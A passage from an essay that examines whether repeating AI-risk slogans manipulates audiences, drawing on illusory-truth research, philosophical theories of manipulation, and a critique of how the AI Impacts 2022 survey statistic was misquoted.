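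Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Persuasive arguments would be expected to produce this pattern, since experts had presumably heard them already. But repetition would produce it too, because the first few encounters with a claim add more to its perceived truth than later ones.

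The survey itself repeated a campaign message, because Kestin and Soares asked people both times whether they agreed with the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. The proportion who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Between the two surveys, people spent about an hour hearing both the claim and the reasons for it. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the reasons, Kestin and Soares would have needed another group that heard the claim just as often but without the reasons. They had no comparison group, so they also could not rule out that people reported stronger agreement because they felt the event called for it. The audience was also unusual, because 93% agreed with the statement beforehand, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

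Changes in public opinion during 2026 are even harder to interpret. AI risk slogans became more common that year, but the hacking of Hugging Face in July, and Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, also gave people more reason to worry. The same events gave campaigners and reporters more occasions to repeat the slogans. If a poll found more fear of AI at the end of the year than at the start, repetition might have contributed a lot, a little or nothing.

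Comparing people who had seen many slogans with people who had seen few would not help much. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, follow campaigners and go to marches, so the group that had seen many slogans would probably be more worried even if the slogans had no effect.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by randomly assigning who sees a claim and how often. For example, they could divide participants into four groups and send each person nine short messages over three weeks. The claim would need new wording because most people who follow the news have already seen the famous slogans. Dash and colleagues suspected that people's familiarity with the disinformation campaigns they studied had weakened their results.

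| What the group receives | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Nine messages on another subject | Shows what people think without the claim |
| The claim once, and eight messages on another subject | Shows the effect of a single encounter |
| The claim nine times, from one named campaign | Shows the effect of repetition, including any backlash |
| The claim once with the main argument for it, and eight messages on another subject | Shows the effect of giving reasons |

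A week after the last message, everyone would rate the claim's truth and give their credence in it as a percentage. The main test would compare people who received the claim nine times with people who received it once. If an AI system caused a serious accident during those three weeks, the news would reach all four groups about equally, so it would not distort the comparison.

The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about this many people:

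n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If the first encounter with an AI risk claim has the same effect as an earlier encounter with a headline, 0.17, and further encounters add as much in proportion as Hassan and Barber found, then going from one encounter to nine would add about 0.14. Detecting that would take about 800 people in each group, or 3,200 in all. Detecting a difference of 0.37 would take only 115 in each group. Orchinik and colleagues recruited nearly 5,000 people for one of their experiments, so a sample of 3,200 is feasible.

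Ideally, the researchers would also run the same four groups with an opposing claim, for example that people will always be able to control AI. Repetition should make both claims seem more true if it works as it does for trivia. Adding these groups would double the size of the experiment.

Participants should also say how important and how interesting they find the subject, whether they would support a freeze, and how far they trust the campaign. The freeze question would give some idea of how repetition affects demands, which people cannot rate for truth. The importance question would address a problem that *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* raises with existing research. Familiarity also makes people like things more and rate them as more important, a tendency psychologists call the mere exposure effect, and most studies do not check whether repetition changes judgements of truth in particular.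 If nine messages made the danger seem more important but did not change people's credence, the repetition would have worked as emphasis. If credence also rose, although the later messages contained no new evidence, the illusory truth effect would be the most likely explanation.

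## The argument that repeating a slogan is manipulative

If repetition makes an AI risk slogan seem truer, campaigners who count on that effect may be manipulating their audience. Whether they are depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. Most place it somewhere between coercion, which leaves a person no reasonable alternative, and rational persuasion, which offers reasons to weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people might call manipulation, including guilt trips, peer pressure, exaggeration and nagging, which relies on repetition.

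### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is commonly thought to bypass reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, but not much else. A slogan does not bypass reason in this sense, because people have to understand it before they can believe it, and they may decide it is nonsense. Extending the idea to every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview would then count as manipulative.

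Several philosophers therefore hold that manipulation engages people's reasoning but makes it work worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin, who describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Repetition looks suspect on this view because familiarity makes a campaigner's claim more believable by roughly the same amount whether the case for it has grown stronger or collapsed.

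Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. Noggle judges this by the influencer's own standards. Someone who is convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone is therefore not manipulating passers-by by chanting to persuade them, because she is trying to give them a belief she thinks is true. But a marcher who puts the danger at 10% and chants "AI Will Kill Us All" to make other people feel certain is manipulating them, because he wants them to be surer than he thinks anyone should be.

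Claudia Mills would probably judge the sincere campaigner more harshly. In her view, manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. A campaigner who sincerely believes in the danger can still know that familiarity is a bad reason to believe in it. If she relies on familiarity anyway because it works, she comes close to Mills's description. Noggle's 2025 definition may bring him nearer to Mills. He now describes manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and taking familiarity for evidence is a mistake even when the belief is true.

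Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. A chant outside OpenAI's offices seems overt, since everyone can see who is chanting and what they want. But Susser and colleagues also think it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, where diners see the food but don't notice how its position affects them. In the same way, passers-by can hear a slogan without noticing what repetition does to their judgement. So it matters whether the message, the aim or the psychological effect has to be hidden. If a hidden effect is enough, a great deal of deliberate rhetoric counts as manipulation, because few listeners can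 say exactly why a speech moved them.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He describes a mother who reminds her daughter of the hardships of raising her in order to get her way over something trivial. The daughter sees through this and gives in anyway. Advertising also works on people who know that it is advertising. Susser and colleagues would reply that the mother has only attempted to manipulate her daughter, because people can take an influence into account once they recognise it. That reply is hard to accept when the daughter has taken her mother's influence into account and still feels too guilty to refuse. Repeating a slogan openly therefore does not rule out manipulation.

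In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2017) distinguished two ways of causing false beliefs. Deception gives a person false information to judge by, while manipulation compromises the judgement itself. For example, a company might manipulate buyers by making its tranquillisers blue, because people associate blue with calm. Buyers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange but otherwise identical ones, though nobody has told them anything untrue. Similarly, a shop might advertise a discount for cash where its neighbour advertises an equal surcharge for credit cards, so that customers wrongly think the first shop is cheaper.

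Cohen's closest example to a slogan is a jingle that gives accurate information about a product but whose pleasant tune gives listeners an unjustified good opinion of it. The slogan "The people building AI say it could kill us all" may likewise be true, yet someone who has heard it fifty times could end up surer of the danger than the people building AI are. If a campaigner intended that, Cohen would presumably call it manipulation without deception, but he would not infer that it was wrong. He thinks deceiving people always counts against an act but manipulating them need not, since smiling to put others at ease and waiting for a good moment to ask a favour are also manipulation. Most philosophers, however, presume that manipulation is wrong unless something cancels or outweighs the wrong.

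### The four steps

The case against repeating slogans can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Repeating a slogan raises people's belief in it without giving them more evidence.
2. The campaigner knows this and repeats the slogan for that purpose.
3. Deliberately raising people's belief without giving them evidence is manipulation.
4. Therefore, a campaigner who repeats a slogan for that purpose is manipulating people.

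The argument does not cover demands such as "Freeze AI now", though their supporters might manipulate people in another way, by wearing them down. Some philosophers count this kind of pressure as manipulation when it falls short of coercion. People who work at the site of a protest cannot escape a chant as easily as passers-by can.

### Repetition that carries some evidence

The first premise is not always true, even where the illusory truth effect occurs, because a repeated claim sometimes carries information about its source. When Guido Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, people who passed him in the last week had better evidence that he was sincere than people who had passed him on the first morning. His sincerity was a reason to look into his claim, but only weak evidence that the claim was right. Researchers who signed the extinction statement in 2023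 and still defend it provide somewhat better evidence for their claim, like the scientist in the earlier example who repeats her warning after another year of research.

The premise therefore needs to say that repetition raises belief by more than any new evidence justifies. The scientist's repetition justified a rise in credence from 31% to 40%, so if a listener's credence rises to 50%, only the last ten points can support a charge of manipulation. When someone sees the hundredth identical placard, nearly all of any increase is unjustified. The revised premise is more accurate but harder to apply to a particular person, because neither listeners nor campaigners can usually tell how much of a belief comes from new evidence and how much from repetition alone.

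### What campaigners know and intend

Many campaigners repeat slogans for other reasons, such as getting noticed or keeping a crowd together, and most have probably never heard of the illusory truth effect. Not knowing about the effect is not a complete defence, since a person can exploit a tendency without knowing its name. Parents and salesmen knew that persistence works long before Hasher and her colleagues' 1977 experiment.

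One way to find out what a campaigner intends is to ask what she would do if repetition made slogans easier to remember but no more believable. She would carry on as before if she wanted attention, but would need another method if she was counting on familiarity to convince people. The way a campaign tests its messages can also show its intent. If it chooses the line that produces the most belief per showing, without checking whether the new believers can say why they believe it, the second premise probably holds.

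Some philosophers would not require such a clear intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate through a mixture of intent and recklessness, by wanting someone to do something and being careless about how she gets them to do it. Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intentions. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives who neglect her. Joan is trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not realize it. Michael Klenk goes further and defines manipulation by carelessness. He says manipulators disregard whether their method shows people any reason to think or act as the manipulators wish.

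If Baron and Klenk are right, the second premise can be much weaker. The campaigner need only want people to believe the slogan, without caring whether they have a reason to. But many people would then be manipulators, including an enthusiastic student who copies a line onto cardboard the night before a march. The accusation better fits the people who decide how often thousands of others will see the line, since they have time to think about its effects and the power to change it.

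Learning about the illusory truth effect changes what a campaigner is responsible for, but it does not turn emphasis into manipulation. A surgeon may know that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. She still has to describe the risk somehow, so knowing this does not make her a manipulator. But she can no longer claim that her choice of words was innocent, and she could easily give both figures. Similarly, a campaigner who knows about the effect could name the source of a claim, or spend part of the poster budget on explaining the claim. If she refuses because an explanation would spoil the effect, she has more or less admitted the second premise.

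A campaigner might reply that repetition will influence people whatever she does, since AI companies repeat their own messages. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to the setting in which people choose, similarly argue that every cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the story of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, and Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse Jones. Campaigners want to protect people, whereas Jones wants to harm his rival, but the story still shows that they need a better defence than inevitability.

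### Clear prose and rhyme

The third premise is false as it stands. A writer who splits a tangled sentence in two makes it easier to read and, if the fluency account is right, a little more believable, without adding any evidence. Dark print on a pale background has the same advantage over faint print. Writers and printers do these things on purpose, some of them knowing that readers will find the result more convincing, but few people would accuse them of manipulation.

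The main reason clear prose is not manipulative is that it also helps readers to judge. Someone who understands an argument is better able to find its flaws, whereas the fiftieth placard gives people nothing to examine that was not on the first. Typography can be manipulative too. A leaflet might print "AI could kill us all" in heavy black type and, below it in pale grey, add that experts in one survey gave a median estimate of 5%. Both lines are legible and neither is false, but the designer has made the alarming line easy to read and the reassuring one hard, which does not help anyone to judge the danger.

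Rhyme is a harder case because it makes a sentence easier to remember but no easier to check. Stop AI's chant "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die" rhymes, perhaps by design. In the experiment on sayings such as "Birds of a feather flock together", rhyme raised belief without adding evidence. According to the third premise, anyone who chooses a rhyme partly because it is convincing is a manipulator.

The psychologists who ran that experiment, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, also found that the rhyme had significantly less influence when they told participants to distinguish a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. People evidently do not regard rhyme as a good reason to believe a claim once they think about it, so a rhyming slogan works partly because they haven't thought about it. But they can hear the rhyme and allow for it. Repetition is harder to allow for because, after a few weeks, people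 often cannot say where they met a claim or how many times. Susser and colleagues' idea of hidden influence explains this difference well.

The purpose of a rhyme matters too. Most people would see nothing underhand in a rhyme that helped a crowd chant in time. They would think worse of a company that tested rhyming and plain versions of a doubtful health claim and chose the rhyme because it kept customers from noticing how doubtful the claim was.

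A better third premise would be that people manipulate others when they deliberately raise others' belief in a claim beyond what the evidence supports, by a means that worsens their judgement. Under this premise, clear prose is not manipulative, and rhyme is manipulative only when somebody uses it to cover up a weak claim. Repetition is still manipulative when the campaigner wants listeners to mistake familiarity for truth. The premise is close to Cohen's definition, though Cohen does not think manipulation is always wrong.

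### Whether repetition gives people a reason

Neil Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* suggests an objection even to the improved premise. Levy argues that nudges do not bypass reasoning, because well-designed ones give people reasons, meaning considerations in favour of an action or belief. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to such considerations, whether or not the person is conscious of it. For example, a person who accepts the standard option on a pension form may be responding sensibly to an implied recommendation from whoever designed the form. A defender of slogans could similarly argue that people who find a repeated claim more believable may be responding to the implied message that somebody stands by it and thinks it matters.

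Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, doubts that implied recommendations are enough to explain the effects of nudges. Making organ donation the default option increases donor numbers more than years of open recommendations from doctors and politicians have, yet an implied recommendation should not be stronger than an explicit one. Grundmann also imagines shoppers who know that a supermarket has arranged its shelves at random. A product's position then implies no recommendation, but he expects that shoppers would still slightly favour products at eye level because they are easier to reach.

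Weaver and colleagues came close to running Grundmann's imaginary test on repetition when they used a duplicated email. The extra copies carried no message from anyone, but they still made an opinion seem more popular. This counts against Levy, though it concerns popularity rather than truth. Orchinik and colleagues' experiment with mostly false headlines counts in his favour. It seems that people partly discount repetition from a bad source but do not reliably ignore repetition that means nothing.

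Even if Levy is right, his argument justifies listeners' response to repetition better than it justifies campaigners' use of it. A shopkeeper who accepts a well-forged banknote has not reasoned badly, since most banknotes are genuine, but the forger has still cheated him. Similarly, if it is reasonable to treat repetition as a sign that others have considered a claim and stand by it, a campaigner who repeats a claim without that backing is exploiting a reasonable habit.

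Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* offers campaigners a stronger argument. It defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. A slogan could do this. Someone who sees "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" for the tenth time may finally look up the argument and come away more or less convinced than before. Repetition would then have prompted the person's own judgement rather than replaced it. Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* raises the opposite concern, that being nudged undermines a person's ability to reason well. Which effect is more common among people who hear AI risk slogans is an empirical question.

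### Whether a small effect is an excuse

Repetition probably moves each listener only a little, so a campaigner might say that it is too weak to be manipulation. Critics have exaggerated such influences before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Phillips, who drew on a large body of evidence to argue that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power over consumers. Effect size matters most to the claim that slogans take away people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies to Susser and colleagues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, and that researchers have to test whether a given technique reduces autonomy. If having seen a headline before raises readers' rating of it by 0.17 standard deviations, they keep nearly all of their freedom to reject it.

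But a weak influence can still be manipulative. A guilt trip that fails is still an attempt at manipulation, and a shop that adds a penny to every bill cheats all its customers, even though none of them loses much. Small effects on each person can also add up. Suppose a campaign reaches ten million people, and repetition leads one in a thousand to sign a petition they would otherwise have ignored. The campaign has gained 10,000 signatures from people whose reasons did not change.

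The size of the effect is a better guide to how much anyone should mind. If a slogan's hundredth appearance makes a barely measurable difference to whether people believe it, listeners have little to complain about and campaigners have little reason to change their posters. An effect that small would also be a poor thing to rely on, since a campaigner who did so would risk being accused of manipulation for little gain.

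### One line from many messengers

The case against campaigners is much stronger when they hide that many repetitions come from one source. When a hundred people chant the same words at a march, bystanders can see that they came together and agreed what to chant. A campaign could instead hide this coordination by writing one sentence and arranging for twenty people to post it over a month as if it were their own idea. Some real methods fall between these two cases.

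| Method | What people can see | What they may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Marchers chant a slogan | One crowd acting together | That the crowd is typical of the public |
| Experts sign a joint statement | One text and a list of names | That every signatory studied the question separately |
| Supporters send a template letter under their own names | Many letters in similar words | That each writer thought of the argument alone |
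| Recruits post a supplied line and do not mention the campaign | Apparently unconnected people who agree | That many people reached the same view independently |

Weak testimony from many people can be strong evidence if it seems independent. Suppose a listener thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being true, and that an ordinary person is 1.2 times as likely to post it if it is true as if it is false. One post should raise the listener's credence to about 12%. Twenty independent posts would multiply the odds by 1.2 twenty times, or by about 38, and raise the credence to 81%. If the campaign would have arranged all twenty posts whether or not the warning was true, the credence should have stayed at 10%.

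This calculation does not depend on the illusory truth effect. The listener has reasoned well from false information about where the posts came from. That makes the case worse by nearly every account of manipulation. The influence is hidden, so it meets Susser and colleagues' definition, and they specifically mention signalling that other people have already decided a certain way as a means of manipulation. It also meets Noggle's definition, even if the campaigner sincerely believes the warning, because she wants people to believe that the messengers are independent and knows that they are not.

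Cohen would probably say that the campaigner has gone beyond manipulation and deceived people. He allows that a person can deceive without saying anything untrue, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a suitcase in plain view so that others will think he is going on a journey. Silence alone is a less clear case, because Cohen accepts that keeping people in the dark is not always deception. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can become deception when people clearly expect to receive it. Viewers generally expect to be told when a campaign has supplied or paid for someone's words, but not when a friend repeats a line from a book.

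The false impression could be very influential. Grundmann recalls Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Several others in the room, secretly working with Asch, gave an obviously wrong answer, and the real participants agreed with them 37% of the time. Asch's participants answered in front of other people, however, and may have gone along without believing what they said. Pillai and Fazio found that, in a busy online feed, a headline seemed no truer when three people had shared it than when one person had. A campaign that disguised its messengers might therefore gain little, but the attempt would still be deceptive.

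Campaigns can recruit messengers honestly. Levy thinks a campaign may choose a source its audience will listen to if this helps people respond to genuine evidence. A campaign might ask a conservative commentator who already fears superintelligence to explain why to conservative viewers. The commentator should believe what he says, and viewers should be able to find out who asked him to say it. Team Human's video makers were open about asking followers to sign a shared statement, so their videos were more like the 2023 joint letter than the twenty disguised posts. Protos's complaint about Irreplaceable's links with the Center for AI Safety raises a fair question about how separate such groups are, but sharing staff is different from giving someone a line to repeat and hiding where it came from.

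Naming the campaign in every post would remove the deception, though perhaps not much of the influence. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, reviewed the evidence on nudges and concluded that their effects do not depend on whether people know about them. They did not study slogans. If the same is true of repetition, viewers who know that twenty posts came from one campaign may still find the claim more familiar and somewhat more believable. But they will at least be able to count the posts as one source.

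## Whether it matters that the claim is true

A campaigner accused of manipulating people with a slogan can reply that the slogan is true. People who object to her method will say that this makes no difference, while others will say that truth excuses her because the listener ends up right. Since nobody yet knows whether the catastrophe claims are true, she might instead say only that she had good evidence. Or she could say that repetition brought her listeners' confidence closer to what the evidence supports. The same slogan can be justified by one of these replies and not by another.

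### When the method is the problem

Suppose two campaigners have equally good evidence, put up the same number of posters and hope that familiarity will convince people. One warns of a catastrophe that happens forty years later, and the other warns of one that never happens. They have treated passers-by identically, and neither could have known which warning would come true. Whether a warning comes true therefore shouldn't decide whether the campaigner wronged anyone. If it did, the ethics of a poster put up in 2026 would depend on an event in 2066.

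One of Cohen's examples shows why a true slogan may still be manipulative. A homeowner who wants more than the market price makes the house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. As with the blue tranquillisers, Cohen counts this as manipulation without deception. If the market had undervalued the house and the smell happened to lead buyers to the right price, the homeowner would still have interfered with their judgement in the same way. The fiftieth poster works a little like the smell. Its words may be true, but the extra belief it produces comes from repetition, which is not evidence about AI.

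The example gives better support for the claim that manipulation can be truthful than for the claim that the campaigner did wrong, because Cohen thinks scenting a house is legitimate marketing. It also seems odd to treat a truthful campaigner and a liar alike. A liar who repeats a claim exploits people's trust in the familiar and also leaves them with a false belief that may frighten them or cost them money. So a person can think that truth does not excuse the method and that falsehood makes matters worse.

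### When the listener ends up right

The best case for excusing repetition when the claim is true is that true beliefs help people act well. A hotel guest who escapes a fire because a stranger kept shouting does not usually complain that the stranger gave no argument. Similarly, if superintelligence would kill everyone, someone who came to believe this through repetition and then supported a ban has helped to save their own life. They would probably be grateful, and a complaint about the campaigner's method would seem trivial.

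Public health is a good place to test this view, because researchers can often establish which claims are true. *Mere Repetition Increases Belief in Factually True COVID-19-Related Information* (Unkelbach and Speckmann, 2021) reports two experiments with 398 people in total, using only true information, some of it well known and some not. Repetition increased belief overall, and significantly more for the lesser-known statements. Unkelbach and Speckmann suggest that this stronger belief gives people a basis for acting, which is the aim of a health campaign.

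Repeated messages about the pandemic could also do harm. Hassan and Barber describe an analysis of two Fox News hosts in early 2020. Tucker Carlson warned from early February that the virus might be a serious threat, while Sean Hannity compared it to flu and did not call it a threat until mid-March. A one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson was associated with 33% more COVID-19 cases on 14 March and 34% more deaths on 4 April. Hassan and Barber presume that viewers believed what they heard repeatedly. But the hosts gave different advice, so the comparison cannot show how much of the harm came from repetition.

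These cases support the common-sense view that repeating "wash your hands" is better than repeating a dangerous falsehood, but they are weaker evidence that truth makes the method acceptable. A belief based on familiarity may also not last long. *One Dose Is Not Enough* reports that corrective information about COVID-19 does less good if misinformation follows it. People who believe a claim only because it is familiar may soon find the opposite claim familiar too, and they lack the arguments against it that they would have if they understood why the original claim was true.

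AI risk campaigns cannot yet defend repeating a claim by showing that it is true. Health officials could check their statements against studies and death records, but the claim in the title "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" has no such test, and if it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. A slogan that gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is even harder to judge by its result, because someone who believed the figure would still think catastrophe unlikely.

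### What the speaker had reason to believe

We usually judge warnings by what the speaker knew at the time. Someone who sees smoke pouring from a theatre stage and shouts "fire" has acted well, even if the smoke came from a machine. A prankster who shouts "fire" without knowing that the theatre is burning may save lives, but only by luck. When people have to decide whether to speak before anyone knows the answer, it is therefore fairer to judge them by whether their evidence warranted the claim than by whether the claim was true. By that standard, a campaigner could be right to warn of a catastrophe that never happens.

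People disagree widely about how well supported the catastrophe claims are. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction. Yudkowsky puts the risk far higher, and many researchers put it close to zero. These are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so a campaigner cannot look up the correct figure.

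She can still have warrant for a more modest claim. The evidence clearly supports saying that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, and probably supports saying that nobody has shown it to be negligible. It does not clearly support "AI Will Kill Us All". A campaign can often gain warrant by choosing a slogan that claims less.

Even a warranted claim can mislead if a campaign repeats it enough. Suppose a campaigner has good grounds for thinking the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and says exactly that. If listeners hear it so often that they come to think catastrophe is more likely than not, they believe something her evidence doesn't support, even though her own claim was warranted. We therefore also need to ask how repetition affects what listeners believe.

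### From 5% to 9%

Suppose that a listener's credence in an AI catastrophe is 5%, and that repetition raises it to 9% without supplying any evidence. These numbers are only an illustration, since no experiment seems to have measured such a change. Whether the listener is now better informed depends on what the evidence supports:

| Credence the evidence supports | Error at 5% | Error at 9% | Effect of repetition |
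|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 8 points | Error doubles |
| 7% | 2 points | 2 points | No change |
| 10% | 5 points | 1 point | Error falls by four-fifths |
| 20% | 15 points | 11 points | Error falls by about a quarter |

If repetition raises a listener's credence from 5% to 9%, it brings the listener closer to what the evidence supports only if the evidence supports more than 7%, the midpoint. Below that, it takes the listener further away. On this view a campaigner might do good by repeating a claim that turns out to be false. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of catastrophe, a listener at 9% is better informed than one at 5%, even though there is an 80% chance that no catastrophe comes.

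Uncertainty about the risk is not always a reason for silence. Suppose a campaigner thinks the evidence is equally likely to support a figure of 1% or 20%, and repetition would raise a listener's credence from 5% to 9%. The listener would move either four points closer to the supported figure or four points further from it, so the average error would stay the same. But someone who gives the two figures equal weight should have a credence of 10.5%, their average, and 9% is closer to that than 5% is. Repetition also does better on squared error, which forecasters often use to score predictions and which treats one large mistake as worse than several small ones. The squared error falls from 225 to 121 if the evidence supports 20%, and rises only from 16 to 64 if it supports 1%.

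The benefit disappears once repetition goes too far. If the evidence supports 20%, a listener who climbs from 5% to 35% is as wrong as before, but in the other direction. The effect also depends on a person's initial credence. Going from 5% to 9% multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If repetition did the same to someone who started at 30%, their credence would rise to about 45%, and their error would grow from 10 points to 25. The same chant could therefore make some bystanders' estimates more accurate and others' less so. The audience at the Harvard event already had a median estimate of about 50%, so repeating the claim to similar people would help only if the evidence supported a higher figure.

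An advantage of this approach is that it depends on what happens to listeners. But it makes it too easy for campaigners to justify repetition, because people who campaign about a danger nearly always think the public underestimates it. An executive who thinks the public overestimates the same danger could use the same reasoning to justify repeating that AI is safe. Both may sincerely think they are bringing the public closer to the evidence, but they cannot both be right.

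### How speakers choose what to repeat

Repetition raises belief in true and false claims alike, so by itself it cannot favour the true ones. The same seems to hold for people's confidence in their judgements. *The illusory certainty* analysed three datasets from 247 people and found that, ten minutes after the first exposure, repetition had made people surer of their answers, even when the answer was "false". Whether the statement was actually true made no difference.

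Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from how speakers choose what to repeat. Suppose a campaign repeats ten claims, and repetition raises listeners' belief in each by four points. If listeners had underrated eight of the claims and overrated two, their average error falls by 2.4 points, since the error shrinks by four points on eight claims and grows by four on two. If the campaign had chosen claims at random and listeners had underrated five, the gains and losses would cancel out. If they had underrated only two, the average error would rise by 2.4 points.

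Scott Alexander made a more general version of this argument in his 2017 essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, under good conditions, it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric weapons, which work equally well for anyone. For instance, a health agency can make a touching film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both films are well made, viewers will find both convincing. Alexander concludes that people who rely on symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence".

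Repetition looks like a symmetric weapon, and Alexander's argument suggests that campaigners should not expect it to settle the debate in favour of the truth. He still says that people should use symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will, so long as they do not mistake them for a long-term solution. This is a reasonable defence of a slogan that draws people to an argument, but a weaker defence of one that replaces the argument, because reasoned debate is the only part of the campaign that gives people who are right an advantage.

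Repetition may not help true and false claims equally. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* suggests, from an experiment with mostly false headlines, that an unreliable source gains less from repeating itself, but listeners can hardly tell which predictions about superintelligence are false. Unkelbach and Speckmann suggest that repetition may instead help falsehoods more, because people are less likely to have heard a false claim already and repetition does most for unfamiliar claims. However, they inferred this from experiments that used only true statements, and Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference of this kind. Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), whose title suggests that an asymmetry can also favour the wrong side.

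If everything depends on the choice of claims, sincerity is not enough to justify repeating one, because the campaigner and the executive are both sincere. A better test is whether evidence changes what the speaker chooses to say. For example, does a campaign check a statistic at its source, change the wording when critics find a mistake, and replace an old figure when a newer one is less alarming? We can ask all three questions about one widely repeated statistic on AI researchers.

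### Half of AI researchers

In a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had told them it had a 10% chance of crashing. They then wrote that, in a 2022 survey of more than 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI systems.

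The survey was real, but the essay described it loosely. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17%. The people it contacted knew the field, but AI Impacts chose them for their conference papers, not because they worked for leading companies.

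The line could come from any of three questions in the survey. For one, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace (2022), who leads the survey, later thought this wording ambiguous, so she added two questions explicitly about extinction. Each of the added questions went to a random subset of respondents.

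| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 48% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | At most half |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | At least half |

The line in the essay seems to combine two of these questions. Its "half" and "10 percent" fit the question about losing control, but its wording, which is about future AI systems in general, is closer to the question with a median of 5%. The answers to the two questions are also inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggests that the two random groups may have differed by chance, or that people found the more specific story easier to believe. Either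 explanation is a reason not to rely heavily on the higher figure.

*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* accuses Harris, Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark of choosing the question with the more alarming answer. That criticism seems fair. The article also says that the survey had a 4% response rate, and that only 149 people answered the broader extinction question. The second figure is misleading, because AI Impacts deliberately gave each extinction question to only some respondents, so the low count doesn't mean that most people skipped it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that a random subset gives an unbiased picture of all respondents. A small subset makes the result less precise, though. With about 150 people, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, before allowing for differences between people who answered the survey and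 people who ignored it.

The line changed as others repeated it. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023), a column from the following month, quoted the essay's statistic and its plane analogy. In a presentation reported by BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*, Harris said that 50% of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans "go extinct from our inability to control AI". He included the correct cause, which the essay had left out, but he dropped the alternative of disempowerment and attributed the answers of people who were asked one question to AI researchers in general.

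The headline on that story was looser still, saying that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Half is probably too low for that claim, since about three-quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above zero. But a reader could easily take the headline to mean that half of researchers expect extinction, which the survey does not show.

AI Impacts lists ten notable places that cited the survey, five of them in the New York Times. A reader who saw all five articles might well have thought the evidence was growing, although they all relied on the same 738 responses.

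### Whether later surveys vindicate the line

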